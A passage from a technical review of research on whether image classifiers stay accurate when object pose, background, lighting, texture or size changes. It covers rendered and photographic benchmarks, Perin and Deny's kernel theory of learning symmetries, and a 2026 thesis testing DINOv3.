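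The wrong labels would help to separate these explanations. If models used position as a cue, they should label off-centre lamps mostly as varied classes but make no such mistake with centred lamps. If the numbers of images were the cause, models should make the same mistake with centred lamps too. If models had no preference, about half of the wrong labels would be varied classes, because these make up 27 of the 53 possible wrong labels.

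A more direct experiment could use a single encoder already shown to be invariant on new objects. Researchers would train two classifiers with it, one on the new classes alone and one on the new classes together with classes whose images vary. The new classes would have only canonical images, and every class would have the same number of images. If the new classes lost robustness only when trained with the varied classes, the cause would be the contrast between them.

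## Checks on photographs and game-engine scenes, 2021 to 2023

Every object in the seven-million-image study was a 3D model in front of a flat picture. Such images look artificial, partly because the light on the object may not match the light in the picture behind it. The large drops in accuracy could therefore come from the rendering rather than from the changes in pose, position, background, lighting and size.

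Comparing two scores on rendered images mostly cancels out any accuracy lost because the images are artificial, but changing a factor may also make an image less realistic. For example, the maker of a 3D chair may put little work into its underside, so tipping the chair over could make it look both unfamiliar and fake. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on these objects is about 30% even at canonical values, which adds to the concern about realism.

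Between 2021 and 2023, researchers responded by labelling existing photographs, collecting new ones, and rendering more realistic scenes.

### Labels for ordinary photographs

For ImageNet-X, annotators marked how each photograph differed from typical ones of its class. The typical photographs were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. Almost every photograph differed in pose or background, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues kept one main factor per photograph, the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written explanation. They then calculated each model's error ratio for each factor by dividing its error rate on photographs with that factor by its overall error rate.

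The ratio also equals the factor's share of the misclassified photographs divided by its share of all photographs. One vision transformer misclassified 16% of the photographs. Its ratios for texture, occlusion (something blocking the object) and subcategory (an unusual type or breed within the class) were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it misclassified about 32% to 34% of the photographs with each of these factors.

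Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied 2,200 models and plotted accuracy per factor for 209 of them. Models with similar overall accuracy had very similar accuracy on each factor. Models made similar types of mistakes whether they were supervised, self-supervised, trained on extra data or trained with robustness methods. Most struggled with subcategory, texture, objects blocking the view, multiple objects and shape, and did comparatively well on pose, background, colour and brightness.

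Faulty labels could explain some of this agreement. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original ImageNet labels with corrected ones from earlier work and found that the label errors clustered on the same factors as the models' errors. If a photograph shows a desk with a laptop on it and the official label names only one of them, very different models can all be marked wrong for naming the other.

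The good result for pose is not direct evidence against the rendered tests, because the annotators' definition of pose included the object's place in the frame. It therefore combined what Ibrahim and colleagues call pose, their most damaging factor, with position, one of their mildest. The photographs also contain only the poses that photographers usually choose, and the training photographs had a similar mix of factors, so a model could do well on all of them and still fail on an unusual pose, such as a chair lying on its side.

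Arithmetic also keeps the ratio for a common factor close to 1. If every photograph has exactly one main factor, then

Σ (share of photographs with the factor × error ratio) = 1

Pose and background are the main factors in about 65% of the labelled photographs, so their average ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, even if all of a model's errors are on those photographs. Texture is the main factor in only 0.6% of the photographs, so its ratio can go much higher. A factor with a high ratio can still account for few errors. With a ratio of 2, texture would account for just over 1% of a model's errors, while pose would account for about a quarter even with a ratio of 0.8.

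The ratios for rare factors are imprecise too. Another object blocking the view is the main factor in only 80 photographs, so a ratio near 2 for the vision transformer has a standard error of about 0.3. The breakdowns by type of object are much noisier. For birds, ResNet-50 has the same ratio, 11.9, for a blocking object, a blocking person and an unusual shape. It would have that ratio if it misclassified every such photograph, and there may have been only one or two of each.

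Youbi Idrissi and colleagues provided better evidence about augmentation in a separate experiment, where they trained the same ResNet-50 many times and changed only the strength of the augmentation and the random seed. Stronger random cropping reduced errors on pose and on partly visible objects. Since "pose" here includes position, the improvement on pose may have come only from off-centre objects. Blurring the training images reduced errors on texture but increased them on pose, as random colour changes did.

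### Photographs with one unusual property

In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected photographs that differ from the training images in only one property, which could be pose, shape, texture, context (the object's surroundings) or weather. OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The researchers searched the web for odd combinations such as "car" and "hotdog", and discarded photographs in which several properties were unusual. The resulting 2,632 new photographs cover ten kinds of object, including cars, chairs and aeroplanes.

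For pose and shape, they also split an existing dataset so that the values in the training and test photographs did not overlap. They removed training photographs that looked too much like the new test photographs. These steps make the test closer to the 2022 experiments than ImageNet-X is, although the models' pretraining still included many ordinary photographs of vehicles and furniture.

In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the collection to 7,983 photographs, partly by adding searches in Chinese. They also tested occlusion by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people over objects, which loses some of the realism the photographs were meant to provide. The table shows how far a finetuned ResNet-50's accuracy fell in each version, compared with ordinary test photographs.

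| Unusual property | First version, in points | Second version, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | −16.0 | −12.4 |
| Shape | −12.0 | −15.2 |
| Pose | −11.4 | −7.8 |
| Texture | −9.0 | −16.3 |
| Context | −6.5 | −18.8 |
| Occlusion | not tested | −25.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs was similar in the two versions, at 85.2% in the first and 83.9% in the second, but the factors ranked differently by how much they reduced accuracy. In the first version, context caused only a small drop, from which Zhao and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied little on an object's surroundings. In the second, context caused the largest drop apart from occlusion.

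A change of 12 points is too large to be sampling noise, since even the smaller version had roughly 500 photographs per factor and a standard error of about 2 points. The new photographs must have been harder for the model in some other way. The ranking in either version therefore depends heavily on which photographs the search found.

The mix of objects also differs between factors, which makes the factors harder to compare. In the second version, dining tables appear in 21% of the photographs with unusual texture but in less than 2% of those with unusual context. If models recognise dining tables poorly, texture will look more harmful than it is. A rendered test avoids this by showing the same objects under every factor.

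The figures for context may also be too small, because Zhao and colleagues cropped each photograph to a box around the object before classifying it, which removed most of the surroundings. An object detector, which finds the object as well as naming it, works on the whole photograph. In the first version, unusual context cut one detector's score from 72.6% to 35.6%.

### What augmentation did for photographs

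Results in the first version fit the idea that simple augmentation helps with appearance but not with three-dimensional change. Zhao and colleagues tried AugMix, a method that blends each training photograph with strongly altered copies of itself. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.9 points for texture, 3.9 for context and 6.0 for weather, but lowered it by 0.2 points for shape and 0.5 for pose. The loss in accuracy from ordinary photographs to unusual poses grew from 11.4 to 14.3 points, mostly because accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by 2.4 points.

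The pattern is less clear in the second version, where AugMix raised accuracy by 3.0 points for weather and 1.7 for context but lowered it by 0.5 for texture. Training on photographs repainted in artistic styles reduced accuracy for every factor except texture. No augmentation noticeably improved accuracy on unusual poses in either version.

Unusual poses reduced accuracy less for NeMo, a network that stores an explicit 3D model of each kind of object, than for a ResNet-50 in estimating objects' orientation. NeMo's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.9%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 62.4% to 45.2%. This suggests that a large loss on unfamiliar poses isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that the same design would help a general classifier with a thousand classes.

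Two unusual properties together lowered accuracy more than their separate effects would predict. In the first version, the classifier kept 87% of its ordinary accuracy with unusual pose and 92% with unusual context. If the two acted independently, it would have kept 80% and scored about 68% on photographs with both, but it scored 60.7%. Abbas and Deny had found that multiplying accuracies predicted the combined effect well for rendered objects, where the same object appears in every condition. The photographs with two unusual properties show different objects from those with one and may be stranger pictures, so the extra loss could come from the collection as well as from the models.

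### Scenes from a game engine

With *PUG* (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics), researchers at Meta aimed to make images more realistic while keeping control over the scene. They used Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to place objects inside complete 3D environments such as a train station or a museum. The engine computes the light for the object and its surroundings together, so the object doesn't look pasted on.

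The ImageNet-style set has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Each object appears in 122 images, which differ from its default image in at most one factor. They cover 64 backgrounds, 18 object orientations, 18 camera orientations, 9 surface textures, 7 lights and 6 sizes. Because the classes come from ImageNet, Bordes and colleagues could test trained models without retraining them.

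The following averages, calculated from the published scores, cover eleven models of the time, including ResNets, vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| What changed | Average accuracy of the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Object turned left or right | 44.4% |
| Size | 41.0% |
| Surface texture | 32.9% |
| Background | 29.3% |
| Object tipped forward or back | 25.9% |
| Object tilted sideways | 24.3% |
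| Light, in a different scene | 8.5% |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same models averaged 78%. The whole difference can't safely be attributed to the factors, because *PUG* gives no accuracy for the default images alone and the quality of the 3D objects varies. A ResNet-101 labelled every soccer ball correctly but only about 6% of the jeeps, which seems low for a car in clear view, even though some were upside down. Game-engine scenes look better than pasted objects, but the original objection still applies to them.

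The result for light is especially hard to interpret. The main text calls the factor light intensity, but the seven settings are colours, including pure red, green and blue. These images also use an opera house as the background, whereas the images for the other factors, apart from background itself, use a plain salt flat. The CLIP model trained on LAION-2B averaged 3.3% over the seven lights. Each object appears once under white light, so if all the model's correct answers came from those images, its accuracy on them would be 7 × 3.3%, or about 23%, which is the highest it could have been. The same model scored 42% on objects of unusual size in the salt-flat scene. The opera house or its lighting therefore seems to have lowered accuracy considerably, even without coloured light.

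A second set, with 215,040 images of 70 animals, contains every combination of background, size, texture and camera angle. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it, withholding some backgrounds. After training on 50 backgrounds, the network reached 80% accuracy on the other 14, and it did much worse after training on only 30.

They then showed some of the animals on every background but kept the rest on the training backgrounds. This made the network worse at recognising the rest on the withheld backgrounds. The half-of-classes experiment, which used less realistic images, also found that varying some classes harmed others. With texture, however, showing at least ten animals in every texture helped the others, so whether varying some classes helps or harms the rest may depend on which factor is varied. Each animal had only one 3D model, so the experiment tested the network only on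 shapes it had seen in training.

### The order of the factors

The next table compares these rankings with the one from the 2022 study. It lists the factors from most to least harmful where the test allows a ranking.

| Test | Order of the factors |
|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, after finetuning | Pose, background, size, position, light colour |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | Texture, subcategory and occlusion among the worst; pose and background among the mildest |
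| Zhao and colleagues, first version | Weather, shape, pose, texture, context |
| Zhao and colleagues, second version | Occlusion, context, texture, shape, weather, pose |
| *PUG*, without light | Tilting or tipping, background, texture, size, turning |

The two rendered tests agree fairly well. In both, tipping an object over or rotating it freely did the most harm, followed by a new background and then a new size. The realistic scenes therefore give some support to the 2022 ranking for these three factors. The support is weaker if all three kinds of rotation count equally. Turning an upright object left or right does little harm, which raises the average for pose in the game-engine test to 31.5%, slightly above the 29.3% for background.

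This distinction may also explain why changes in pose seem to cause far fewer errors in photographs. People photograph a bus from the front, the side and the back, but seldom when it is lying on its roof. An "unusual pose" found on the web is probably closer to an object that has been turned than to one that has been tipped over. In Alcorn and colleagues' test, turning an object also caused fewer errors than tipping or tilting it.

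Different changes labelled "lighting" can have very different effects. A coloured spotlight was the least harmful change in the 2022 study, but coloured light was by far the most harmful in the game-engine scenes. We can't infer from either result how models cope with a dark room.

The 2022 study left out some factors that affect models' performance on photographs. Occlusion was among the worst factors in ImageNet-X and the worst in the second OOD-CV collection, and texture ranked high in both. A model could therefore pass all five of the 2022 tests and still have trouble recognizing a partly hidden chair in an unusual fabric.

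### The size of the drops

The sizes of the losses agree much less than the rankings from the two rendered tests do. For pose, the average loss in the 2022 study was 50 points after finetuning, compared with 11.4 and 7.8 points in the two OOD-CV collections. The range of poses could explain this roughly fivefold difference as well as rendering could. In the game-engine test, which used the same renderer and objects throughout, accuracy differed by 20 points depending only on the axis around which the object rotated.

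Large losses also occur on real photographs, as ObjectNet showed, although pose was only one of several things that changed there.

The game-engine results allow one more comparison with the 2022 study, even without a score for the default images. If two factors share the same default, the unknown accuracy cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other:

gap for A − gap for B = accuracy with A changed − accuracy with B changed

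In the game-engine scenes, tipping or tilting an object reduced accuracy by 16 points more than changing its size did. In the 2022 study, changing pose reduced accuracy by 30 points more than changing size. Changing the background reduced accuracy by about 12 points more than changing size in the game-engine scenes, but by only 2 points more in the earlier study. So even where the factors fall in the same order, the gaps between them differ a lot. Greater realism may contribute to this, but so may differences in the ranges tested, the models and their training.

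### The order of the models

Two tests could produce very different drops in accuracy and still rank the models in the same order. Within ImageNet-X, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well. Bordes and colleagues, however, found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor in their scenes.

These findings are compatible. The ImageNet-X factors divide up the same photographs used to measure overall accuracy, so accuracy by factor is bound to agree with overall accuracy to some extent. The game-engine test uses new images, but its reported statistics are consistent with a sample of only nine models. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation for camera roll was 0.61, so the test could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

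ImageNet accuracy is still an unreliable guide in some individual comparisons. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 84.3% on ImageNet, and Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, scored 83.6%. In the game-engine scenes, Swin did better on every factor, by 19 points when the object turned left or right. We can't tell whether it was more robust or just better at recognising these 3D objects. In the first OOD-CV collection, a small version of Swin lost about as much accuracy as ResNet-50 did.

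The game-engine scores also suggest that more pretraining data does not reliably improve robustness. BiT, a ResNet pretrained on 300 million images, was less accurate on every factor than a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet-1k, though their different training recipes may have mattered more than the data. Two pairs of CLIP models allow a closer comparison, because the models in each pair share an architecture and differ mainly in whether they were trained on 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs. The larger dataset raised accuracy on pose, size and background by 1 to 2 points with the smaller architecture, but lowered it on all three with the larger one. The 2022 study, which used pasted objects, also found that the larger dataset had almost no benefit for pose or size.

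## A theory of why robustness does not spread between classes, 2024 to 2025

In both the seven-million-image study and the game-engine scenes, varying some classes could make a model worse at recognising the others. Perin and Deny gave a mathematical account of a closely related failure in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024; journal version 2025). They asked whether a network trained on some classes at every angle, and on another class at only some angles, would recognise that class at the missing angles.

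### Rotated digits with one missing pose

Perin and Deny used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They rotated every image to eight angles, 45 degrees apart. Nine of the ten digits appeared in training at all eight angles, but the tenth never appeared upright. They repeated the experiment with each digit as the incomplete class.

They trained three networks from scratch: a small CNN, a small vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. All three recognised new images about as well as training images when training had included that combination of digit and angle. The networks did much worse on upright images of the incomplete digit, even though training had usually included the same handwritten digit at the other seven angles. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the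 training images didn't help.

Adding training angles helped, and with enough of them the networks succeeded. With eight angles, the nearest training view of an upright 5 is tilted by 45 degrees, but with 36 angles it is tilted by only 10. The two images then look nearly the same, so a network can succeed without learning anything general about rotation.

One flaw in the experiment is that an upside-down 9 looks much like an upright 6, so in two of the ten runs the model had to distinguish between images that barely differ. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure, because accuracy rose with the number of angles even though the ambiguity remained.

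### Very wide networks as kernel machines

To explain the failure, Perin and Deny replaced the network with kernel regression, an older method whose predictions have an exact formula. A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer. As the width grows, with the weights scaled to match, each weight needs to change less during training. In the limit of infinite width, training the network amounts to kernel regression.

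A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two images. Kernel regression predicts the label of an image x from its similarity to the training images:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the training images, and the coefficients αᵢ make f reproduce every training label exactly. For an infinitely wide network, the architecture alone determines the kernel. Training sets the αᵢ but doesn't change how similar any two images are under the kernel. If an upside-down 4 is more similar to a 6 than to an upright 4 under this kernel, training on other rotated digits won't change that.

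### The formula for a missing view

The orbit of an image is the set of images we get by turning it through all the angles. The similarity of two images in an orbit depends only on the angle between them, so the views at 0 and 45 degrees are as similar as those at 90 and 135. If we write the similarities in a table, each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call this a circulant matrix.

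Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, each with one orbit of N images. Suppose also that their images are listed alternately and that the similarity matrix K of all 2N images is circulant too. Multiplying a circulant matrix by a wave, a regular pattern of ups and downs along the list, returns the same wave multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue λ. A large eigenvalue means that kernel regression fits the pattern easily. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 form the fastest possible wave, and its eigenvalue is often small because regression with most kernels more easily fits labels that change slowly between similar images.

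Suppose that one image with label +1 is missing and that the regression predicts 1 − ε for it, so that ε is the error. Kernel regression picks the missing value that gives the whole list of labels y the lowest cost, yᵀK⁻¹y. The correct labels consist entirely of the fastest wave, while an error at a single image spreads equally over all 2N waves. The cost is therefore

2N/λ_N − 2ε/λ_N + ε²⟨1/λ⟩

where λ_N is the eigenvalue of the fastest wave and ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all waves. The cost is lowest at

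ε = (1/λ_N) ÷ ⟨1/λ⟩

An error of 0 means the prediction is perfect. If the error is below 1, the prediction is still positive and the predicted class is correct. Above 1, the prediction turns negative and the class is wrong.

### Four images worked through

The smallest example has two objects, A and B, each with an upright and an upside-down view. If the views are ordered A upright, B upright, A upside down, B upside down, the first row of the similarity matrix is (1, a, b, a), where a is the similarity between a view of A and a view of B, and b is the similarity between the two views of the same object.

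Multiplying this row by (1, −1, 1, −1) entry by entry and adding the results gives the eigenvalue of the fastest wave, 1 − 2a + b. The slowest wave, (1, 1, 1, 1), gives 1 + 2a + b, and the two waves in between both give 1 − b. The table uses b = 0.5 and two values of a.

| | a = 0.7 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2a + b | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 − b (twice) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − 2a + b | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of the four inverses | 3.59 | 1.40 |
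| Error | 2.79 | 0.80 |
| Prediction (correct label +1) | −1.79 | +0.20 |

With a = 0.7, the missing view of A looks more like B than like the other view of A, and the regression assigns it to B. With a = 0.3, the prediction is far from the correct value of 1 but has the right sign.

The error falls below 1 only when a is less than about 0.41. At a = 0.45 the regression still fails, although the missing view is more similar to the other view of A (0.5) than to either view of B. It fails because the two views of B together outweigh the one other view of A.

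### Separate classes and dense orbits

Perin and Deny conclude from the formula that success requires the classes to be far enough apart and each orbit to contain enough closely spaced views.

Their simplest test case shows both. Each class is a ring of evenly spaced points. The two rings are parallel in three-dimensional space, and every point lies midway between two points of the other ring. In an invented example, the rings have radius 1 and lie 0.67 apart, and two points at distance d have similarity exp(−d²/2). The formula then gives these errors for one missing point.

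| Points per class | Angle between neighbours | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1.55 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.14 |
| 6 | 60° | 0.34 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.07 |

With four points per class, moving the rings from 0.67 to 1.5 apart also lowers the error, from 1.14 to 0.56, which is enough to get the class right.

In both cases the regression succeeds because the missing point has close neighbours with the right label, or because the points with the wrong label are far away. It never uses the fact that the points form a ring. The theory's central claim is that a conventional network can fill small gaps in its training data but has no mechanism for applying a rule about rotation from one class to another.

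### From rings to digits

Real digits don't alternate so neatly in the space of images. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the similarity matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant, though they admit that nothing justifies this step in advance. They tested the resulting formula on many random pairs of digits from different classes. The error it predicted closely followed the exact error of kernel regression for infinitely wide MLPs with one and five hidden layers, and for a CNN with an ordinary last layer. It roughly followed the errors of a conventionally trained MLP of normal width.

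For MLPs, the two conditions also correspond to measurable properties of the images. The eigenvalue of the fastest wave grew roughly in line with the squared distance between the average images of the two orbits. The average inverse eigenvalue was larger when the orbit had a small radius, meaning that rotation changed the image little. A perfectly round "o" has a radius of zero because rotation doesn't change it.

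The match was less close in more realistic settings. With 13 handwritten images per class, the formula still predicted which pairs of classes would be harder, but not the size of the errors. With all ten digits, the accuracy of both the formula and a trained MLP rose gradually as the number of angles grew, without the sudden jump one might expect if the network had at some point learned rotation.

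### Networks with the symmetry built in

In the four-image example, suppose turning an object doesn't change its features. Then b = 1, so the eigenvalue 1 − b is zero and its inverse is infinite. This makes the average inverse infinite too, so the error is zero as long as A and B differ.

Some architectures guarantee robustness to certain changes. A network is equivariant to a change if the change alters its features in a fixed, predictable way. For example, shifting an image shifts a CNN's response maps. If the last layer then averages each map over all positions, the output is invariant to position.

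Perin and Deny compared two CNNs on digits shifted sideways. Both had the same earlier layers, but only one had averaging at the end. That one made no error on the position missing from training, to within numerical precision, while the other generalised poorly. Similarly, Madan, Henry and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen combinations of digit and position collapsed without the final pooling step.

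However, the perfect score depended on pixels that left one edge of the image reappearing at the other, and on the network keeping every response instead of subsampling. Ordinary CNNs such as ResNet-50 also average at the end, but they subsample in earlier layers, which is one reason a one-pixel shift can change their prediction.

Averaging over positions gives no guarantee on rotated digits, but the errors were remarkably low, perhaps because a digit's small strokes look similar at different angles. A version whose filters didn't overlap failed on some pairs of digits. The formula was less accurate for the averaging network on rotated digits, so it doesn't explain the low errors well.

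Researchers can build a symmetry into a model only if they know it beforehand and can express it mathematically. This is fairly easy for shifts and for rotations within the image plane, because both only move pixels around. Rotation in three dimensions is harder because it also reveals parts of the object that were hidden.

### How far the theory reaches

The theory is exact only for networks of infinite width, whose kernel never changes. In networks of normal width, the kernel changes quickly during the first few epochs, usually in a way that suits the task. This change seems to have mattered little for the digits, but those networks were small and started from random weights. The encoders in the 2022 study had already learned from a million or more photographs, so the similarities between images in their representations were very different from those in an untrained network.

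The digits also rotated only within the image plane. Perin and Deny argue that networks that fail at such a simple change are unlikely to learn harder ones, such as rotation in three dimensions. This argument is reasonable for networks trained from scratch, but it is less convincing for pretrained encoders, because photographs show many objects from both the front and the side but few of them tilted.

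The simple formula covers only one missing view. Perin and Deny also give a version for several missing views, but it requires solving a system of equations and is harder to interpret.

### What it explains about the 2022 class results

In the half-of-classes experiment, the classes that never varied had only one view in training. Perin and Deny don't work through this case, but kernel regression gives a simple answer under some assumptions. Let g be the similarity between an upright and a rotated view of the same object. Let objects A and B have similarity c in the same pose and c × g in different poses. A appears in training only upright, with the label +1.

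If B also appears only upright, with the label −1, the prediction for a rotated A is

f = g

This is positive, so the class is right. If B appears both upright and rotated, the prediction for the rotated A becomes

f = (1 + c)g − c

With c = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the prediction falls from 0.3 to −0.26, so A now gets the wrong label even though its own training images have not changed.

So the kernel view can explain how varying some classes harms the others. It resembles the earlier explanation that a classifier treats an unusual pose as evidence for the varied classes.

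The kernel view also fits the finding that freezing the encoder made little difference to the gap. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder works with fixed similarities, much as the theory assumes. Finetuning can change the similarities, but evidently not in a way that helped the never-varied classes.

The density condition fits the results on long-tailed data, where networks were less invariant on classes with fewer rotated examples.

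In the calculation above, varying B lowers the prediction for A by c(1 − g), so the harm should be greatest for similar classes. But Ibrahim and colleagues found the smallest gaps for the most similar classes. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because they measured similarity from word use rather than from images.

Position is a harder test of the theory. In the calculation, A gets the wrong label only if g is below c/(1 + c), which can't exceed 0.5. The two groups of classes were almost 46 points apart on position, even though encoders that cope well with off-centre objects might be expected to have a high g for it. Measuring g in those encoders would show whether their features change enough with position to bring g below that threshold.

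The theory doesn't explain why more pretraining data failed to narrow the gap, because it doesn't model pretraining. It also can't explain how Biscione and Bowers's networks learned features that worked for entirely new objects, because a network with a fixed kernel can't learn new features.

### Kernels that adapt

Perin and Deny leave open whether networks could learn symmetries when their features change substantially during training. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, studied kernels that change during training. Their method repeatedly fits a kernel regression, measures which combinations of inputs affect its output most, and adjusts the kernel to emphasise them.

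The task was to add two numbers on a clock with 61 hours. Its symmetries are the changes that leave the sum the same, such as swapping the numbers, or raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. Each number has its own separate input, so 5 is no more similar to 6 than to 40. After training on a random half of the 3,721 pairs, the kernel got all the others right, and its adjusted features reflected the symmetries. A kernel that adapts its features can therefore learn a symmetry even when the examples it relates don't look alike.

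But success depended on which pairs were missing. When Tomàs and colleagues trained on every pair except the doubles, such as 5 + 5, accuracy on the doubles was 0%, even though the training set held 98% of all pairs. That training set was symmetric, since every pair also appeared with its numbers swapped. Removing one random pair broke the symmetry and raised test accuracy to 98% with one type of kernel. With another type, they had to remove 200 pairs to reach 91%.

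This is very different from photographs of chairs, but it suggests that a systematic gap in the training data can be much worse than a random one of similar size, and missing poses are usually systematic gaps.

Murray, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias and Invariance*, proved a more optimistic result for Hopfield networks, a simple kind of network that stores patterns as memories. Their patterns were graphs (sets of points joined by lines), and each orbit contained every renumbering of one graph's points. The network could store the whole orbit from a random sample, and the sample did not need to be larger for larger orbits. But the samples were drawn evenly from the whole orbit, and there was no second class to which the network could assign the patterns left out of the sample. Neither condition holds when one class lacks a particular pose.

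### Learning the rotation itself

The laboratory that proposed the theory also proposed a more direct remedy. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a network to learn how rotation changes its features. They rotated digits in steps of 36 degrees but trained on only five of the ten angles, from −72 to 72 degrees. They left out the digit 9 to avoid confusion with 6.

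Their network has an encoder and an operator, which is a matrix. Multiplying the encoder's features by this matrix should have the same effect as turning the digit by one step. During training, the network receives two views of a digit with their angles, undoes both rotations in the features, and learns to make the results match. Larger turns need only more multiplications, so an operator learned from small turns can also undo large ones.

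At test time the network isn't given the angle, so it tries undoing each of the ten possible rotations and keeps the one that brings the features closest to those of 2,000 reference digits.

| Model | Accuracy at the five training angles | Accuracy at the five unseen angles |
|---|---|---|
| Same network without an operator | 74–79% | 25–32% |
| Predefined operator, angle unknown | 87% | 86–87% |
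| Predefined operator, angle given | 96% | 96% |

An operator that the network learned from scratch did about as well as the predefined one. The main difficulty was finding the angle. In a separate check with 2,000 reference digits, the network identified the right angle only about 72% of the time, though it named the right digit 87% of the time.

The result shows that the failure on unseen angles can be avoided, at least for small digits. But every class had the same limited range of angles, so the experiment tested transfer between angles, not between classes. Training also required the angle of every image, which ordinary photo collections don't include. For rotation in three dimensions, Dinh and Deny don't know how many layers an encoder would need for such an operator to work, and they note that nobody has yet shown these methods handling unfamiliar views in large, complex datasets.

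## Current encoders and vision-language models under the same changes, 2024 to 2026

In an August 2026 master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, Leinberger tested several successors to the eleven models of the 2022 study, up to DINOv3. The tests used Unreal Engine 5, a newer version of the engine behind *PUG*, and three 3D models from each of 55 categories of everyday objects and vehicles.

### Five factors in new game-engine scenes

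In the reference image, the camera faces the front of the object in natural light. The object has its original surface and stands in a plain scene without fog. Each of the other images changes one of these settings. The published accuracy for each setting is based on 160 images, so one image changes it by about 0.6 percentage points.

For most encoders, Leinberger used k-nearest neighbours. This method freezes the encoder, finds the labelled ImageNet photographs whose features are most similar to those of the rendered image, and predicts a class by a vote among their labels. For ResNet-50, Leinberger used the model's own ImageNet classifier. Neither method trains on rendered images, so "canonical" again means only the reference setting.

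The table gives each factor's average gap over all its changed settings, calculated from the published accuracies. The share of accuracy lost is in brackets, and "L" marks the large version of an encoder.

| Factor changed | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 43.8% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Viewpoint | −13.9 (32%) | −9.1 (20%) | −11.1 (59%) |
| Surface material | −12.0 (27%) | −14.3 (32%) | −13.5 (72%) |
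| Background | −2.0 (5%) | −2.8 (6%) | −1.8 (9%) |
| Lighting | +3.1 | −2.3 (5%) | −3.9 (21%) |
| Fog | +1.9 | +4.4 | +0.6 |

DINOv2-L lost about a third of its accuracy on new viewpoints, while ResNet-50 lost well over half. ResNet-50 has the smaller gap because it started with less than half of DINOv2-L's accuracy.

Leinberger ranks the factors by the range between the scores at the best and worst settings. For DINOv2-L, the range is 25.6 points for viewpoint, 21.3 for material, 7.5 for background, 4.4 for lighting and 1.9 for fog. A range tends to grow with the number of settings even when the factor has no effect. Six independent scores, each with a standard error of 4 points, would typically spread over about 10 points by chance. Leinberger's scores share the same objects, so chance should spread them less, but the ranges for background and lighting are still weak evidence of any effect.

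The apparent benefit of fog is also doubtful, since DINOv2-L got only three more images right with fog and ResNet-50 only one more. Leinberger suggests that fog and dim light hide distracting background detail. That is plausible, but he tested only one strength of fog.

One background, a living room, clearly lowered the older ResNet-50's accuracy, from 18.8% to 7.5%, while DINOv2-L's fell only from 43.8% to 38.8%.

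### Comparison with the 2022 drops

The closest match in the 2022 study is CLIP's zero-shot test, because CLIP was not trained on canonical images either. It lost 47% of its accuracy when the pose changed, 22% when the background changed and 6% when the colour of the light changed. All three networks in the table above also lost more accuracy to viewpoint than to background, but their losses to background and lighting are too close to rank.

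The sizes of the losses can't be compared directly. Ibrahim and colleagues rotated objects freely, whereas Leinberger's objects always stand upright and the camera takes only five positions. Ibrahim and colleagues also measured their average pose gap of −50 points after finetuning on a single pose, and Leinberger's encoders had no such finetuning. Leinberger did not vary position and kept every object within 60% of the frame, so his thesis has no results to compare with the 2022 results for position and size.

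The comparison with ResNet-50 is fairer because it uses the same images. The two newer encoders lose a smaller share of their accuracy than ResNet-50 when viewpoint or material changes. Part of that advantage could come from the different methods used to get a label from each network.

### The view from above

For DINOv2-L and ResNet-50, accuracy fell most when the camera was above the object, from 43.8% to 18.1% for DINOv2-L and from 18.8% to 1.9% for ResNet-50. DINOv3-L's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 21.9% with the same camera position.

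These scores require the exact ImageNet class, such as "folding chair". Leinberger also scored DINOv2-L by counting any answer in the right broad category as correct, such as any kind of chair, and its accuracy then fell from 59.7% to 25.5%. That is a relative drop of 57%, about the same as the 59% drop for exact classes, although Leinberger describes it as proportionally larger. The encoder therefore mostly misses the broad category when objects are viewed from above, and confusion between closely related classes explains little of the loss.

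Photographs taken from directly above are rare in ordinary collections, which fits the earlier explanation that networks fail on views missing from their training. The objects may also be harder to tell apart from above, where, as Leinberger points out, a chair, a table and a dishwasher look much alike. The back view, on which DINOv2-L lost 15.6 points, may have a similar problem, since the objects include washing machines, microwaves and monitors, whose backs are fairly plain. Some of these images may not show enough to identify the object. Asking people to label the same images would show how much of the loss is due to the encoders, but the thesis includes no such test.

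### Accuracy lost before any factor changes

DINOv2-L labelled 81.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and 38.6% of the whole rendered set. On the reference images, where the objects face the camera with their original surfaces, it labelled 43.8% correctly. About 37 points of the 42.5-point drop therefore occurred before any factor changed. Leinberger nevertheless calls the high score on photographs "an illusion of robustness" and blames shortcuts such as texture and background.

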